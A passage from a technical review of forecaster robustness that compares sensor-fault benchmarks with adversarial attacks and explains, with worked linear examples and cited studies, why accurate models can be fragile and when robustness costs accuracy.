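| Penmanshiel | ModernTCN | GRU | GRU | 0.71 | 0.07 |
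| ETTh1 | PatchTST | DLinear | GRU | 0.64 | −0.32 |
| Traffic | PatchTST | ModernTCN | DLinear | 0.71 | −0.57 |

None of these correlations is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.79 with seven models. In these results, the error of more accurate models tends to rise by a larger percentage during a fault, but on three of the datasets it still tends to be lower than that of less accurate models because it starts lower.

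The model with the lowest clean MSE also has the lowest worst-scenario error on only one of the four datasets. On the other three, its worst-scenario error is 3% to 8% above the lowest. When Windmann and colleagues gave mild faults more weight, the most accurate model had the lowest worst-scenario error on three of the four datasets. For faults of this size, clean error is an imperfect but reasonably safe guide, at least among models trained on the task.

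The pretrained Chronos-2 is a partial exception. On Traffic, its clean MSE of 0.602 is third best, but a stuck sensor nearly doubles its error to 1.150. Only the simple repetition rule does worse with that fault. On the Beijing and Penmanshiel data, Chronos-2 is at best marginally better than repeating the last reading, even with intact sensors.

TS-Fault and SensorFault-Bench both include ETTh1 and have five types of forecaster in common, counting Chronos and Chronos-2 as one. The order by degradation is nearly the same in both. GRU is the least sensitive, followed by DLinear (a linear model), and Chronos is the most sensitive. PatchTST and the seasonal repetition rule take third and fourth place, but in opposite orders. The size of the degradation differs greatly between the benchmarks. For example, PatchTST's error grows by a factor of 190 in TS-Fault and 1.3 in SensorFault-Bench.

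### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

Models with different architectures differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much robustness can vary among models with similar clean error. SensorFault-Bench offers a more controlled comparison, because Windmann and colleagues repeated the training and selection of each model with three random seeds. On the Beijing data, the three resulting PatchTST models had clean MSEs of 0.338, 0.333 and 0.330, but their worst-scenario degradations were 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35, respectively.

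To find out why, the team examined the 14 PatchTST configurations from the second run whose clean validation errors were within 3% of the best. Four of them combined a wide internal representation with a high learning rate. A single spike was the most damaging fault for all four, and their degradation averaged 2.39. The other ten averaged 1.33, and noise damaged them most. The two groups had almost the same error on clean test data, 0.340 and 0.336, so someone choosing by clean error could not have told them apart. The selection rule happened to pick the most fragile of the 14.

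### Training against attacks, testing on faults

PGD adversarial training uses a PGD attack to alter the training inputs, so that the model learns to forecast well from inputs chosen to mislead it. Windmann and colleagues applied it to five architectures and measured the change in worst-scenario degradation under sensor faults, where a negative change is an improvement.

| Dataset | Average change in degradation | Most damaging type of fault |
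|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | −0.136 | Changed values, mainly noise |
| Penmanshiel | −0.059 | Changed values, mainly noise |
| ETTh1 | 0.000 | Stuck sensors and missing data |
| Traffic | +0.023 | Stuck sensors and missing data |

PGD training helped where the worst faults shift many readings by a modest amount, as PGD does, but not where they replace long stretches of data with an old reading. Training on other simulated faults, such as gradual drift and lost packets, did reduce degradation on Traffic by 0.025. RevIN, which rescales each window by its own mean and spread, increased average degradation on all four datasets.

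The increase on Traffic is small and uncertain, with a 95% interval of −0.008 to 0.062 across the five architectures. The average change was positive with all three seeds, but the architectures responsible differed. PatchTST got worse with the first seed and better with the other two, while the GRU did the reverse. In two of the three runs, worst-scenario error fell but degradation still rose, partly because clean error had also fallen. Adversarial training therefore seems to have given no reliable protection against faults on Traffic, but the evidence is too weak to conclude that it did harm.

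### Why a fault test cannot replace an attack test

Both benchmarks average over randomly drawn faults, whereas adversarial error is the error under the worst change the budget allows. As the five-reading example showed, the worst change can do far more damage than random changes of the same size. A fault test therefore gives at best a lower bound on adversarial error, and only when the faults fit within the attacker's budget. A low score does not show how much damage a deliberate search would do.

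Fault tests can miss large differences in how easily pretrained models can be attacked with gradients. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, PGD did many times more damage to TimesFM than to Moirai. In TS-Fault, the average error ratio was 555 for TimesFM and 366 for Moirai, so the two models would seem similarly fragile from the fault results alone. The figures from the two studies are not directly comparable because the studies use different error measures and input lengths.

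An attack test cannot replace a fault test either. A model that withstands shifts of 0.1 standard deviations may still fail when a sensor spikes by 7.5 standard deviations or has been frozen for two days.

Studies of image classification test more directly whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that networks trained on a few synthetic corruptions were mostly robust only to those corruptions, and that networks trained against PGD became less robust to changes in contrast. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also found that training against one type of attack can make a network more vulnerable to another.

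Robustness to attacks sometimes carries over to other corruptions. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), all but one of the adversarially trained classifiers also did better than a standard one on noise, blur and similar corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) surveyed the literature and found no agreement on the question. There is even less evidence for forecasting, because neither fault benchmark included attacks. Windmann and colleagues left them out deliberately, since an attack depends on the model it targets and they needed the same faults for every model.

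Neither benchmark shows how often its faults occur in practice. Both teams simulated the faults instead of taking them from incident records, and Windmann and colleagues warn that their scores cannot certify a system as safe. An operator would need to replay recorded faults from its own sensors to learn which benchmark is closer to its situation.

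## Why can a more accurate forecaster be easier to attack?

A forecaster often gains accuracy by responding more strongly to small movements in its input, and an attacker can create such movements. For a linear forecaster, the error on the unaltered window and the sum of the absolute values of the weights determine how much damage the attacker can do.

### The worst case for a linear forecaster

Suppose a forecaster predicts one value as a weighted sum of its readings, ŷ = w·x + b. Write e = y − ŷ for the residual, which is its miss on the unaltered window. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε adds a change δᵢ of at most ε to each reading, and the residual becomes e − w·δ. Each reading contributes at most ε|wᵢ| to the shift. The attacker can reach this limit for every reading at once, by moving the readings with negative weights in the opposite direction from the others. The largest possible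 shift is therefore ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Since the attacker will choose the direction that adds to the existing miss,

worst absolute error = |e| + ε‖w‖₁

The five-reading forecaster described earlier has ‖w‖₁ = 1.4, so a budget of 0.1 kW moves its forecast by 0.14 kW. Averaged over windows, the adversarial MAE is the clean MAE plus ε‖w‖₁. For the MSE, the square has to be expanded before averaging:

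adversarial MSE = E[e²] + 2ε‖w‖₁ · E|e| + ε²‖w‖₁²

The first term, E[e²], is the clean MSE. The middle term multiplies the clean MAE by the weights. The last term does not depend on accuracy and grows with the square of the budget, so it is the largest of the three at large budgets.

Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, prove this formula and extend it to other budgets. With an ℓ2 budget, the square root of the sum of squared weights, ‖w‖₂, replaces ‖w‖₁. They also show that the adversarial MSE is between one and two times E[e²] + ε²‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the norm that fits the budget. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (2022) gives the same result for a finite dataset, so a tester can calculate the adversarial error of a linear one-step forecaster from its residuals and weights without running an attack.

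When a model forecasts several steps, each step has its own weights, but the same altered window is used for all of them. Applying the formula to each step and averaging the results therefore gives only an upper bound. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) shows that, for an ℓ2 budget of ε, the maximum shift of the whole forecast is exactly ε times the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input.

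### Three simple forecasters

This example compares three forecasters on a smooth series. Linear extrapolation continues the latest trend by predicting 2xₜ − xₜ₋₁, so its weights are 2 and −1 and ‖w‖₁ = 3. Repeating the last value has ‖w‖₁ = 1, and a constant forecast has ‖w‖₁ = 0. Their clean MAEs, in that order, are invented values of 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0. A Gaussian series with a correlation of 0.9444 between neighbouring values and 0.7978 between values two steps apart would produce errors in these proportions. The table shows each forecaster's adversarial MAE at five attack budgets and the rank correlation between the adversarial and clean rankings.

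| Forecaster | ε = 0 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 9.6 |
| Repeat the last value | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Constant | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| ρ with clean ranking | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Extrapolation falls behind repeating the last value at ε = 0.2 and behind the constant at ε = 0.8. The constant overtakes repeating the last value at ε = 2.0, and from there the order is fully reversed. So with the same three forecasters, accuracy can appear to predict either robustness or fragility, depending on the attack budget. This fits the published comparisons, where rankings held best when attacks added little error.

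Better accuracy does not always require larger weights. For the Gaussian series above, the most accurate forecaster that uses two readings has weights of about 1.77 and −0.87. Its clean MAE (0.48) and ‖w‖₁ (2.64) are both lower than extrapolation's, so it beats extrapolation at every budget, but it does worse than repeating the last value once ε exceeds about 0.32.

### Similar readings, very different weights

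Forecasters with very different weights can have similar errors on clean data because neighbouring readings are nearly equal. Suppose the last two readings are 2.00 and 2.02 kW and the next is 2.04 kW. A forecaster that repeats the last value predicts 2.02 kW. One with weights of 3 on the latest reading and −2 on the one before predicts 2.06 kW. Both miss by 0.02 kW, but the sums of their absolute weights are 1 and 5. If an attacker can change each reading by up to 0.1 kW, the worst error is 0.12 kW for the first forecaster and 0.52 kW for the second.

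The attacker does this damage to the second forecaster by changing the readings to 1.90 and 2.12, which increases the step between them from 0.02 to 0.22. If steps that large are very rare in the test data, clean error barely measures how a forecaster responds to them.

Because neighbouring readings are nearly equal, their weights are also hard to estimate. Ribeiro and Schön give formulas for how noise affects clean error and the weights in least-squares regression. When the training data are plentiful and representative, noise with variance σ² adds about σ²/n to the clean MSE for each independent direction of variation in the input, where n is the number of training examples. It adds about σ²/(nλ) to the squared ℓ2 norm of the weights, where λ is the variance of the data in that direction. If two neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9444, the variance of their difference is 1/35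 of the variance of their sum. Noise therefore adds 35 times as much to the squared norm in the difference direction as in the sum direction, while adding the same amount to clean error.

### Neural networks

A neural network has no fixed weights on its readings, but close to a given window it behaves much like a linear forecaster. The gradient of the forecast with respect to the input, g(x), takes the place of the weights:

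worst absolute error ≈ |e| + ε‖g(x)‖₁

Ribeiro and Schön note that FGSM relies on this approximation. The gradient differs from window to window, so a network can be stable on one day's data and fragile on the next day's.

The approximation ignores curvature, so for a smooth network its error grows roughly with the square of ε. It can overestimate or underestimate the shift an attacker can cause. Take a forecaster with a single input, f(x) = tanh(5x), whose output stays between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the slope is 5, so the formula gives a shift of 5 for a budget of 1, but the true maximum is about 1. At x = 1 the curve is almost flat, so the formula gives a shift of only 0.0014 for a budget of 1.5, but the attacker can move x to −0.5 and change the forecast by about 2.

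Models that sort their inputs into bins, such as Chronos, have no useful gradient, because a change within a bin has no effect on the output, while one that crosses a boundary changes it abruptly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that switching between subnetworks also disrupts the gradient in TimeMoE, which uses only a few of its many subnetworks for each input. That would explain why their black-box attack did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did.

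An attacker can also exploit near-linear behaviour without computing a gradient. Anand and Pappas attacked Spacetime, a forecaster built from state-space models, which update an internal state at each time step. Their method multiplies the whole input window by a factor, assuming the forecast will grow in proportion. They choose the largest factor that won't trigger an alarm on forecast errors. On daily US births, this raised the MAE from 379 to 922.

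Anand and Pappas conclude that the locally linear structure that makes these forecasters accurate also makes them easy to attack. Their experiment supports the claim about attacks better than the claim about accuracy, because they did not compare Spacetime with a less linear model of similar design. Their attack also uses the true future values, which a real attacker would have to estimate. On the births data, it raised the error much more than PGD did, but PGD left the error almost unchanged at 379.5 and was probably badly tuned.

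### Predictive but fragile features

The weights on individual readings explain only part of this vulnerability, since networks also combine readings into patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that image classifiers are vulnerable because they use patterns that predict the right answer but that small changes to an image can reverse.

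They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if E[y · f(x)] is positive, so that it tends to agree with the class. It is robustly useful if the average remains positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each input:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

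A feature is useful but non-robust if it helps prediction on unaltered data but not on data an attacker has altered. Ordinary training doesn't avoid such features, because they reduce error on unaltered data just as other useful features do.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They slightly altered each training photograph so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. A new classifier trained on it still classified ordinary test photographs with good accuracy, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the assigned class.

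In another experiment, they rebuilt the training photographs to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained classifier used. Ordinary training on these photographs produced a classifier that was accurate on clean data and fairly robust to attack. The same held for a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset, so the data must account for part of the vulnerability.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that several research groups, some sceptical at first, replicated and extended these findings. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim to have found the only cause, and they cite another researcher's adversarial examples that do not use such features.

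Their experiments involved classification, but Ribeiro and Schön give a regression example in which many weak inputs add up to an accurate and fragile forecast. Let the outcome y have a standard normal distribution. Each of m inputs equals y plus independent standard normal noise, all divided by √m, and the forecaster gives every input a weight of 1/√m. The noise averages out, so the clean MSE is 1/m, but ‖w‖₁ grows as √m. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the formula gives:

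| Inputs (m) | Clean MSE | ‖w‖₁ | Adversarial MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.0 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 3.2 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 10.0 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 31.6 | 10.16 |

A constant forecast of zero has an MSE of 1 whatever the attacker's budget, so with 100 inputs the attacked forecaster is already worse than one that ignores its data. But going from one input to ten lowers both the clean and the attacked error. Additional inputs help under attack until the shift the attacker can cause outgrows the noise they remove.

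This result depends on dividing the inputs by √m, which makes each one smaller as m grows while the attacker's budget stays at 0.1. Without the division, the forecaster would take a plain average, ‖w‖₁ would stay at 1, and more inputs would make it both more accurate and more robust. Whether weak signals are fragile therefore depends on their size relative to the allowed change. For a grid operator, a hundred weak indicators of demand are risky if an attacker can change each by more than its normal variation.

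*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) tested whether adversarial training discards weak inputs. A small network had to reproduce 100 inputs after compressing them into 20 numbers. Thirty inputs had values up to 6, and seventy weak ones had values up to 0.2. At all four sparsity settings (how often inputs were zero), the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy weak inputs. The ordinary network kept all 100 at two of those settings.

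This result agrees with the account by Ilyas and colleagues, but the set-up makes it fairly easy to obtain. Elimadi set the attack budget at a tenth of the input's average ℓ2 size, which comes mostly from the strong inputs. That budget is roughly 1, about five times the highest value a weak input can take, so the attacker could erase any weak input completely. The experiment also involves reconstruction rather than prediction.

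Elimadi was following up on another explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. An attacker can then disturb an important feature by changing many unrelated features that overlap with it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) presents evidence that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. The paper does not test whether changing superposition changes robustness in full-size models, because it had no way to control superposition in them.

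### Overfitting that clean data does not reveal

A forecaster can also become sensitive by fitting noise in its training data. This overfitting usually increases error on new data, but models with far more parameters than training examples can sometimes fit noisy data exactly and still predict well, which researchers call benign overfitting.

Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that benign overfitting may be benign only on clean data. They study linear regression in which the true relationship is robust because its weights have a limited norm. Of the many sets of weights that fit the training data exactly, they use the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Under conditions that make the overfitting benign, and with enough noise in the data, the excess clean error (the error beyond that of the true relationship) goes to zero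 as the training set grows, but the excess error under attack goes to infinity for any fixed ℓ2 attack budget.

To fit the noise in its training data, the model needs substantial weights in directions where the inputs vary very little. A typical new input has only small components in those directions, and their effects on the forecast mostly cancel, but an attacker can change the input in all of them together so that their effects add up. Hao and Zhang identify the fitted noise as the cause because the fit remains robust when the training data has no noise. In that case, the fitted weights are a projection of the true ones and cannot have a larger norm. They prove a similar result for two-layer networks, in a simplified regime where training hardly changes the network's internal weights.

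Other results on linear models show that fitting the training data exactly is not harmful in itself:

- In Ribeiro and Schön's analysis of inputs that vary equally in all directions, adding inputs makes the smallest-norm fit less sensitive to ℓ2 attacks. With a true squared weight norm of 2 and a noise variance of 1, the squared norm of the fitted weights is about 2.0 with twice as many inputs as training examples, and 0.31 with ten times as many. In their experiments ‖w‖₁ did not fall in the same way, so the added inputs gave no such protection against ℓ∞ attacks.
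- According to *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), the smallest-norm fit also minimises the adversarial error on the training data, provided the budget is below a certain threshold. This is compatible with Hao and Zhang's theorem, which concerns new data and a fixed budget.
- Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy training data and still be close to optimal both on clean data and under moderate attacks. Hao and Zhang point out that this line of work assumes a low level of noise.

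There is little direct evidence on whether fitting noise makes real forecasters fragile. Anand and Pappas continued training an electricity forecaster on attacked inputs, and its MAE on clean inputs fell from 48.2 to 46.4 kW, which they attribute to less overfitting. They report no comparison with the same amount of extra training on clean data, which might have lowered the error too. On San Francisco traffic, the same procedure raised the error on clean inputs by about 6%.

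### Design choices that change sensitivity

Several design choices have improved accuracy on clean data while making forecasters easier to disturb. The table separates the experimental measurements from the researchers' untested explanations. The first three rows come from Zhang and colleagues and the last from Windmann and colleagues.

| Design choice or property | Measured effect | Untested explanation |
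|---|---|---|
| Input window of 512 readings instead of 128 | Lower clean error, but more than seven times the error under PGD | The attacker has more readings to alter |
| More parameters | Usually more degradation under PGD | Larger models offer more exploitable directions |
| Reliance on the latest readings | Largest gradients close to the start of the forecast | For Moirai's fixed sensitive positions: it reads the input in blocks |
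| Reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) | Lower clean error on two of four datasets; more degradation under sensor faults on all four | None offered |

The linear formula suggests that a longer window accounts for only part of the sevenfold increase. If the attacker can alter four times as many readings and the forecast is, on average, just as sensitive to each one, the forecast shifts four times as far and the total error grows somewhat less than fourfold. The attacker's budget may also have contributed. It grew with the window's variance, which tends to be higher because a longer window usually covers more of a daily or weekly cycle. Zhang and colleagues did not separate these effects.

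Anand and Pappas also found that, in a simplified linear model of a noisy sine wave, error under attack rose with window length and with forecast horizon. Their theory attributes such growth to unstable internal dynamics, which amplify a disturbance at each step. But in the window-length test, the part of the model that reads the input was stable, so instability in that part cannot explain the increase.

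A longer window does not always make a forecaster more sensitive. A forecaster that averages its last L readings gives each one a weight of 1/L, so its total sensitivity, ‖w‖₁, is 1 for every L. Something similar may explain why Su and colleagues found that SegRNN became more robust as its window grew. Total sensitivity matters more than the number of readings, and clean error does not measure it.

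**Input position.** Zhang and colleagues calculated the gradient for every reading and counted how often each position was among the 25 most sensitive. The latest readings, closest to the start of the forecast, came up most often. We would expect this of an accurate forecaster, since those readings usually contain the most information about the next value. In the three-forecaster example, an attacker can do the most damage to extrapolation by altering only the last two readings. However, a large gradient at a position does not prove that a full attack there would do the most harm.

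Larger models may have more exploitable directions, but only because extra parameters can make the forecast steeper in some existing directions. They cannot add new ones, since a window of 128 readings has 128 dimensions however many parameters the model has. The evidence for an effect of size is also thin, because the four model families that PGD could attack were listed in only two or three sizes each. SimBA showed no consistent effect of size, so the trend under PGD may partly reflect how useful gradients are for attacking different models.

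**Pretraining.** Zhao and colleagues suggest that the pretrained forecasters were so fragile in TS-Fault because they had learned strong expectations about rhythm, smoothness and how series move together. Such expectations would help on clean data but amplify the error when a fault changes those patterns. Zhao and colleagues call this mechanism plausible but did not test it, which would require comparing the same architecture with and without pretraining.

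**Instance normalisation** with RevIN subtracts the window's mean and divides by its spread before the data enters the model, then reverses both steps on the forecast. The evidence here is more controlled because Windmann and colleagues trained the same four architectures with and without RevIN. The table gives the average changes, where a positive number is worse.

| Dataset | Clean MSE | Worst-scenario error | Worst-scenario degradation |
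|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing air | +0.005 | +0.025 | +0.053 |
| Penmanshiel | −0.001 | +0.037 | +0.110 |
| ETTh1 | −0.045 | +0.010 | +0.124 |
| Traffic | −0.063 | +0.071 | +0.267 |

On ETTh1 and Traffic, RevIN made the models more accurate on clean data and less accurate under the worst fault, so the increase in degradation does not come only from dividing by a smaller clean error. With RevIN, average degradation and worst-scenario error rose on every dataset for all three random seeds. The benchmark did not test whether RevIN also makes forecasters easier to attack.

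RevIN's arithmetic gives some reason to expect that it can make a forecaster easier to attack. Adding the same amount to every reading raises the window's mean by that amount and leaves the spread unchanged, so the forecast rises by that amount too. The entries of each forecast step's gradient g must therefore sum to 1, so ‖g‖₁ is at least 1. This means a one-step forecaster with RevIN is always at least as sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack as repeating the last value, whereas a network without RevIN could learn to respond more weakly. A single large spike also increases the window's spread, which rescales the whole forecast.

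A model's robustness also depends on how far the rest of the network raises its sensitivity above this lower limit. TimesFM and UniTS both use RevIN, but in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, TimesFM was by far the easiest model to attack, while UniTS was among the hardest.

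## Must robustness cost accuracy?

Making the best possible forecaster for noisy data harder to attack usually reduces its accuracy on clean data. A less accurate forecaster may be able to become both harder to attack and more accurate on clean data.

Clean error can be a poor guide to robustness even if there is no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Windmann and colleagues trained PatchTST models on the Beijing data, and the one most sensitive to sensor faults was also slightly less accurate than one of the others. Switching to that other model improves both accuracy and robustness.

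*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image classifiers and found that smaller input changes were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. This correlation does not prove that any one of them would have to lose accuracy to become more robust, because the classifiers also differed in design.

The claim that accuracy and robustness must trade off is about the best achievable combinations of clean and adversarial error, known as the Pareto frontier. A model on the frontier cannot reduce one error without increasing the other.

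### A classification task with an unavoidable conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The class y is either +1 or −1. One strong input equals y with probability p, for instance 95%. Each of d weak inputs has a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

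With 10,000 weak inputs and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages them is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise cancels out. But an attacker who can change each input by 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak input from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier's clean error rate is q, its accuracy under this attack is at most q · p/(1 − p). For p = 0.95 and a clean accuracy of 99%, the limit is 19%. The arithmetic behind it is simple:

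- The strong input is wrong in 5% of clean cases. A classifier that errs in only 1% of all cases must get at least four fifths of these right, by following the weak inputs.
- The attacker reverses the weak inputs. In the 95% of cases where the strong input is right, the result looks exactly like a clean case from the other class in which the strong input is wrong.
- The classifier therefore follows the weak inputs at least four fifths of the time and is right in at most a fifth of these cases, which is 19% of the total. In the remaining 5%, all the inputs point to the wrong class.

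More training data would not remove this conflict. The proof assumes an imperfect strong input, weak inputs that supply the missing information, and an attack budget of at least 2η. If the strong input were always correct, a classifier could use it alone and be both accurate and robust.

### The trade-off in linear regression

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies a case closer to forecasting, in which the outcome is a weighted sum of independent, normally distributed inputs plus noise, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. The paper proves that every model on the frontier uses the true weights, all reduced by the same factor.

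Their formulas give the following errors for a single input with a true weight of 1, when the input and the noise both have variance 1 and the budget is 0.5:

| Weight used by the model | Clean MSE | Adversarial MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Clean error is lowest at the true weight of 1, so any gain in robustness raises it. But reducing the weight to 0.9 raises clean error by only 1% and lowers adversarial error by almost 6%. Near its minimum, clean error rises only with the square of the reduction, while adversarial error falls roughly in proportion to it. Reducing the weight below about 0.5 raises both errors.

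This trade-off depends on noise. Without noise, the true weight has a clean error of 0 and an adversarial error of 0.25. Reducing the weight to 0.9 raises the clean error to 0.01 and the adversarial error to 0.28. In this noiseless case, the formulas give no trade-off until the budget exceeds about 0.8 standard deviations of the input. Real outcomes are never fully predictable, so the best forecaster is likely to face some trade-off.

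The assumption of independent inputs fits forecasting less well, because neighbouring readings are usually similar. Robustness therefore probably reduces accuracy less in forecasting. Forecasters can have the same clean error and very different sensitivity to attack, as in the earlier example with weights of 3 and −2.

### Data without a conflict

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that common image datasets do not force a trade-off, because images of different classes are far apart. On CIFAR-10, the smallest ℓ∞ distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, about seven times the usual attack budget of 0.031. The paper's other three datasets are also well separated, apart from a few duplicates and very noisy images.

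"A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness" proves that if classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate even when an attacker can move each image by any distance less than r. The classifier assigns each image to the nearest class, and such a move cannot bring an image closer to another class than to its own. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example overlap, so they do not meet this condition.

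The classifier in the proof needs the distance to every possible image of each class, which no finite training set provides. Yang and colleagues found that existing robust training methods did much better on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, improved test accuracy on both clean and attacked images for two of the methods.

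Regression has no such gaps between classes. Suppose two windows differ by 0.1 kW in every reading and are followed by loads of 2.0 and 2.3 kW. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 kW per reading can change either one into the window halfway between them. Any forecast for that window misses one of the two loads by at least 0.15 kW.

*Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther et al., 2026) proves a similar result for world models, forecasters that predict how a robot's surroundings will change in response to its actions. The paper studies models with an encoder, which compresses an image into a short code, and a predictor, which calculates the next code. If the encoder gives an image exactly the same code after every allowed alteration, and the predictor is accurate on unaltered images, the model is also accurate under attack, because the predictor receives the same code either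 way.

This proof also requires clean observations to be separated by enough that an attacker cannot move one closer to another than to its original value. If meter readings were always multiples of 0.1 kW and an attacker could change them by less than 0.05 kW, rounding to the nearest 0.1 kW would be a perfect encoder. With finer readings, an attacker can move 2.04 kW to 2.06 kW and change the rounded value from 2.0 to 2.1. Coarser rounding makes such changes rarer but discards information that the forecast may need.

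In practice, even an imperfect encoder made attacks succeed much less often. Rathbun and colleagues fine-tuned encoders to give attacked images nearly the same codes as clean ones. On three simulated control tasks, this cut the share of attacks that made one world model rank the attacker's plan first from 63–90% to 7–15%. The model's value estimates for clean images hardly changed. In two other world models, training only the predictor against attacks gave little or no protection and hurt performance on clean images.

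### A trade-off caused by limited data

Robust training can also raise clean error even when the true relationship is perfectly accurate and robust. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this for linear regression without noise, using the smallest weights that fit the training data.

In a simplified version of their example, the true weights on two inputs are 1 and 0, and the original training data contain no information about either. The smallest-norm fit sets both to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example in which both inputs equal 1 forces the weights to sum to 1, so the fit sets both to 0.5. This moves the first weight closer to its true value but the second further from it. If the first input has variance 1 and the second has variance 9, the clean MSE rises from 1 to 2.5. Enough further data would correct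 the error.

They also prove that robust self-training avoids this loss of accuracy in their noise-free setting. The method trains an ordinary model, uses it to label additional inputs, and then trains a robust model on both the original and the newly labelled data. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% accuracy on clean inputs and 0.8% under attack, while adversarial training gave 87.3% and 45.8%. Adding self-training with 500,000 unlabelled images raised the adversarial training results to 91.8% and 58.5%, recovering about half of the lost clean accuracy.

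Their theorem assumes that the allowed changes to an input leave the correct answer unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for an invisible change to a photograph, but a real rise in recent consumption should usually change the demand forecast. In classification, more data does not always remove the trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that it persists in a simplified pretrained classifier even with unlimited training tasks and unlimited examples per task.

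### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for those with the lowest average loss after the worst allowed change to each of the n training windows:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

In practice, for each training batch, an attack such as PGD searches for a damaging change to every window. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss on the altered windows, keeping the true outcomes as targets. PGD may miss the worst change, so the model learns to resist only the changes the attack finds.

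For a linear one-step forecaster with weights w, an ℓ2 attack of size at most ε can raise the squared error to (|e| + ε‖w‖₂)², where e is the error on the unperturbed input. Adversarial training minimises this worst-case error, so it penalises large weights. This can reduce overfitting when data are scarce, but with plentiful data it can move the weights away from their most accurate values.

Javanmard and colleagues found this pattern. With fewer training examples than parameters, moderate adversarial training lowered clean error. With ten examples per parameter, clean error hardly changed at small training budgets, then rose quickly as the budget grew. Tsipras and colleagues saw a similar reversal in image classifiers, most clearly on handwritten digits.

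*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports that, on time series with little training data, adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6%, depending on the budget, and clean accuracy by 0.4%.

### The measured cost in image classification

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with five attack budgets, which makes the loss of accuracy easy to see. The table gives accuracy in percent.

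| Training budget | Clean | Under attack, ε = 1/255 | Under attack, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 57.9 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 20.5 |
| 2/255 | 91.1 | 85.8 | 28.7 |
| 4/255 | 88.5 | 83.9 | 36.6 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 43.1 |

As in the linear example, the first gains in robustness require the least loss of accuracy. Training with a budget of 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by 2 points and raised accuracy under an attack of the same size by 29 points. On another dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points and raised accuracy under attack by 18.

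*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained classifiers from a public leaderboard with that of ordinary models. The next table shows how many percentage points lower the adversarially trained classifiers scored on average. The last column includes only classifiers for which Bunzel found a published result for exactly the same architecture.

| Dataset and budget | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
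|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 (41 models) |
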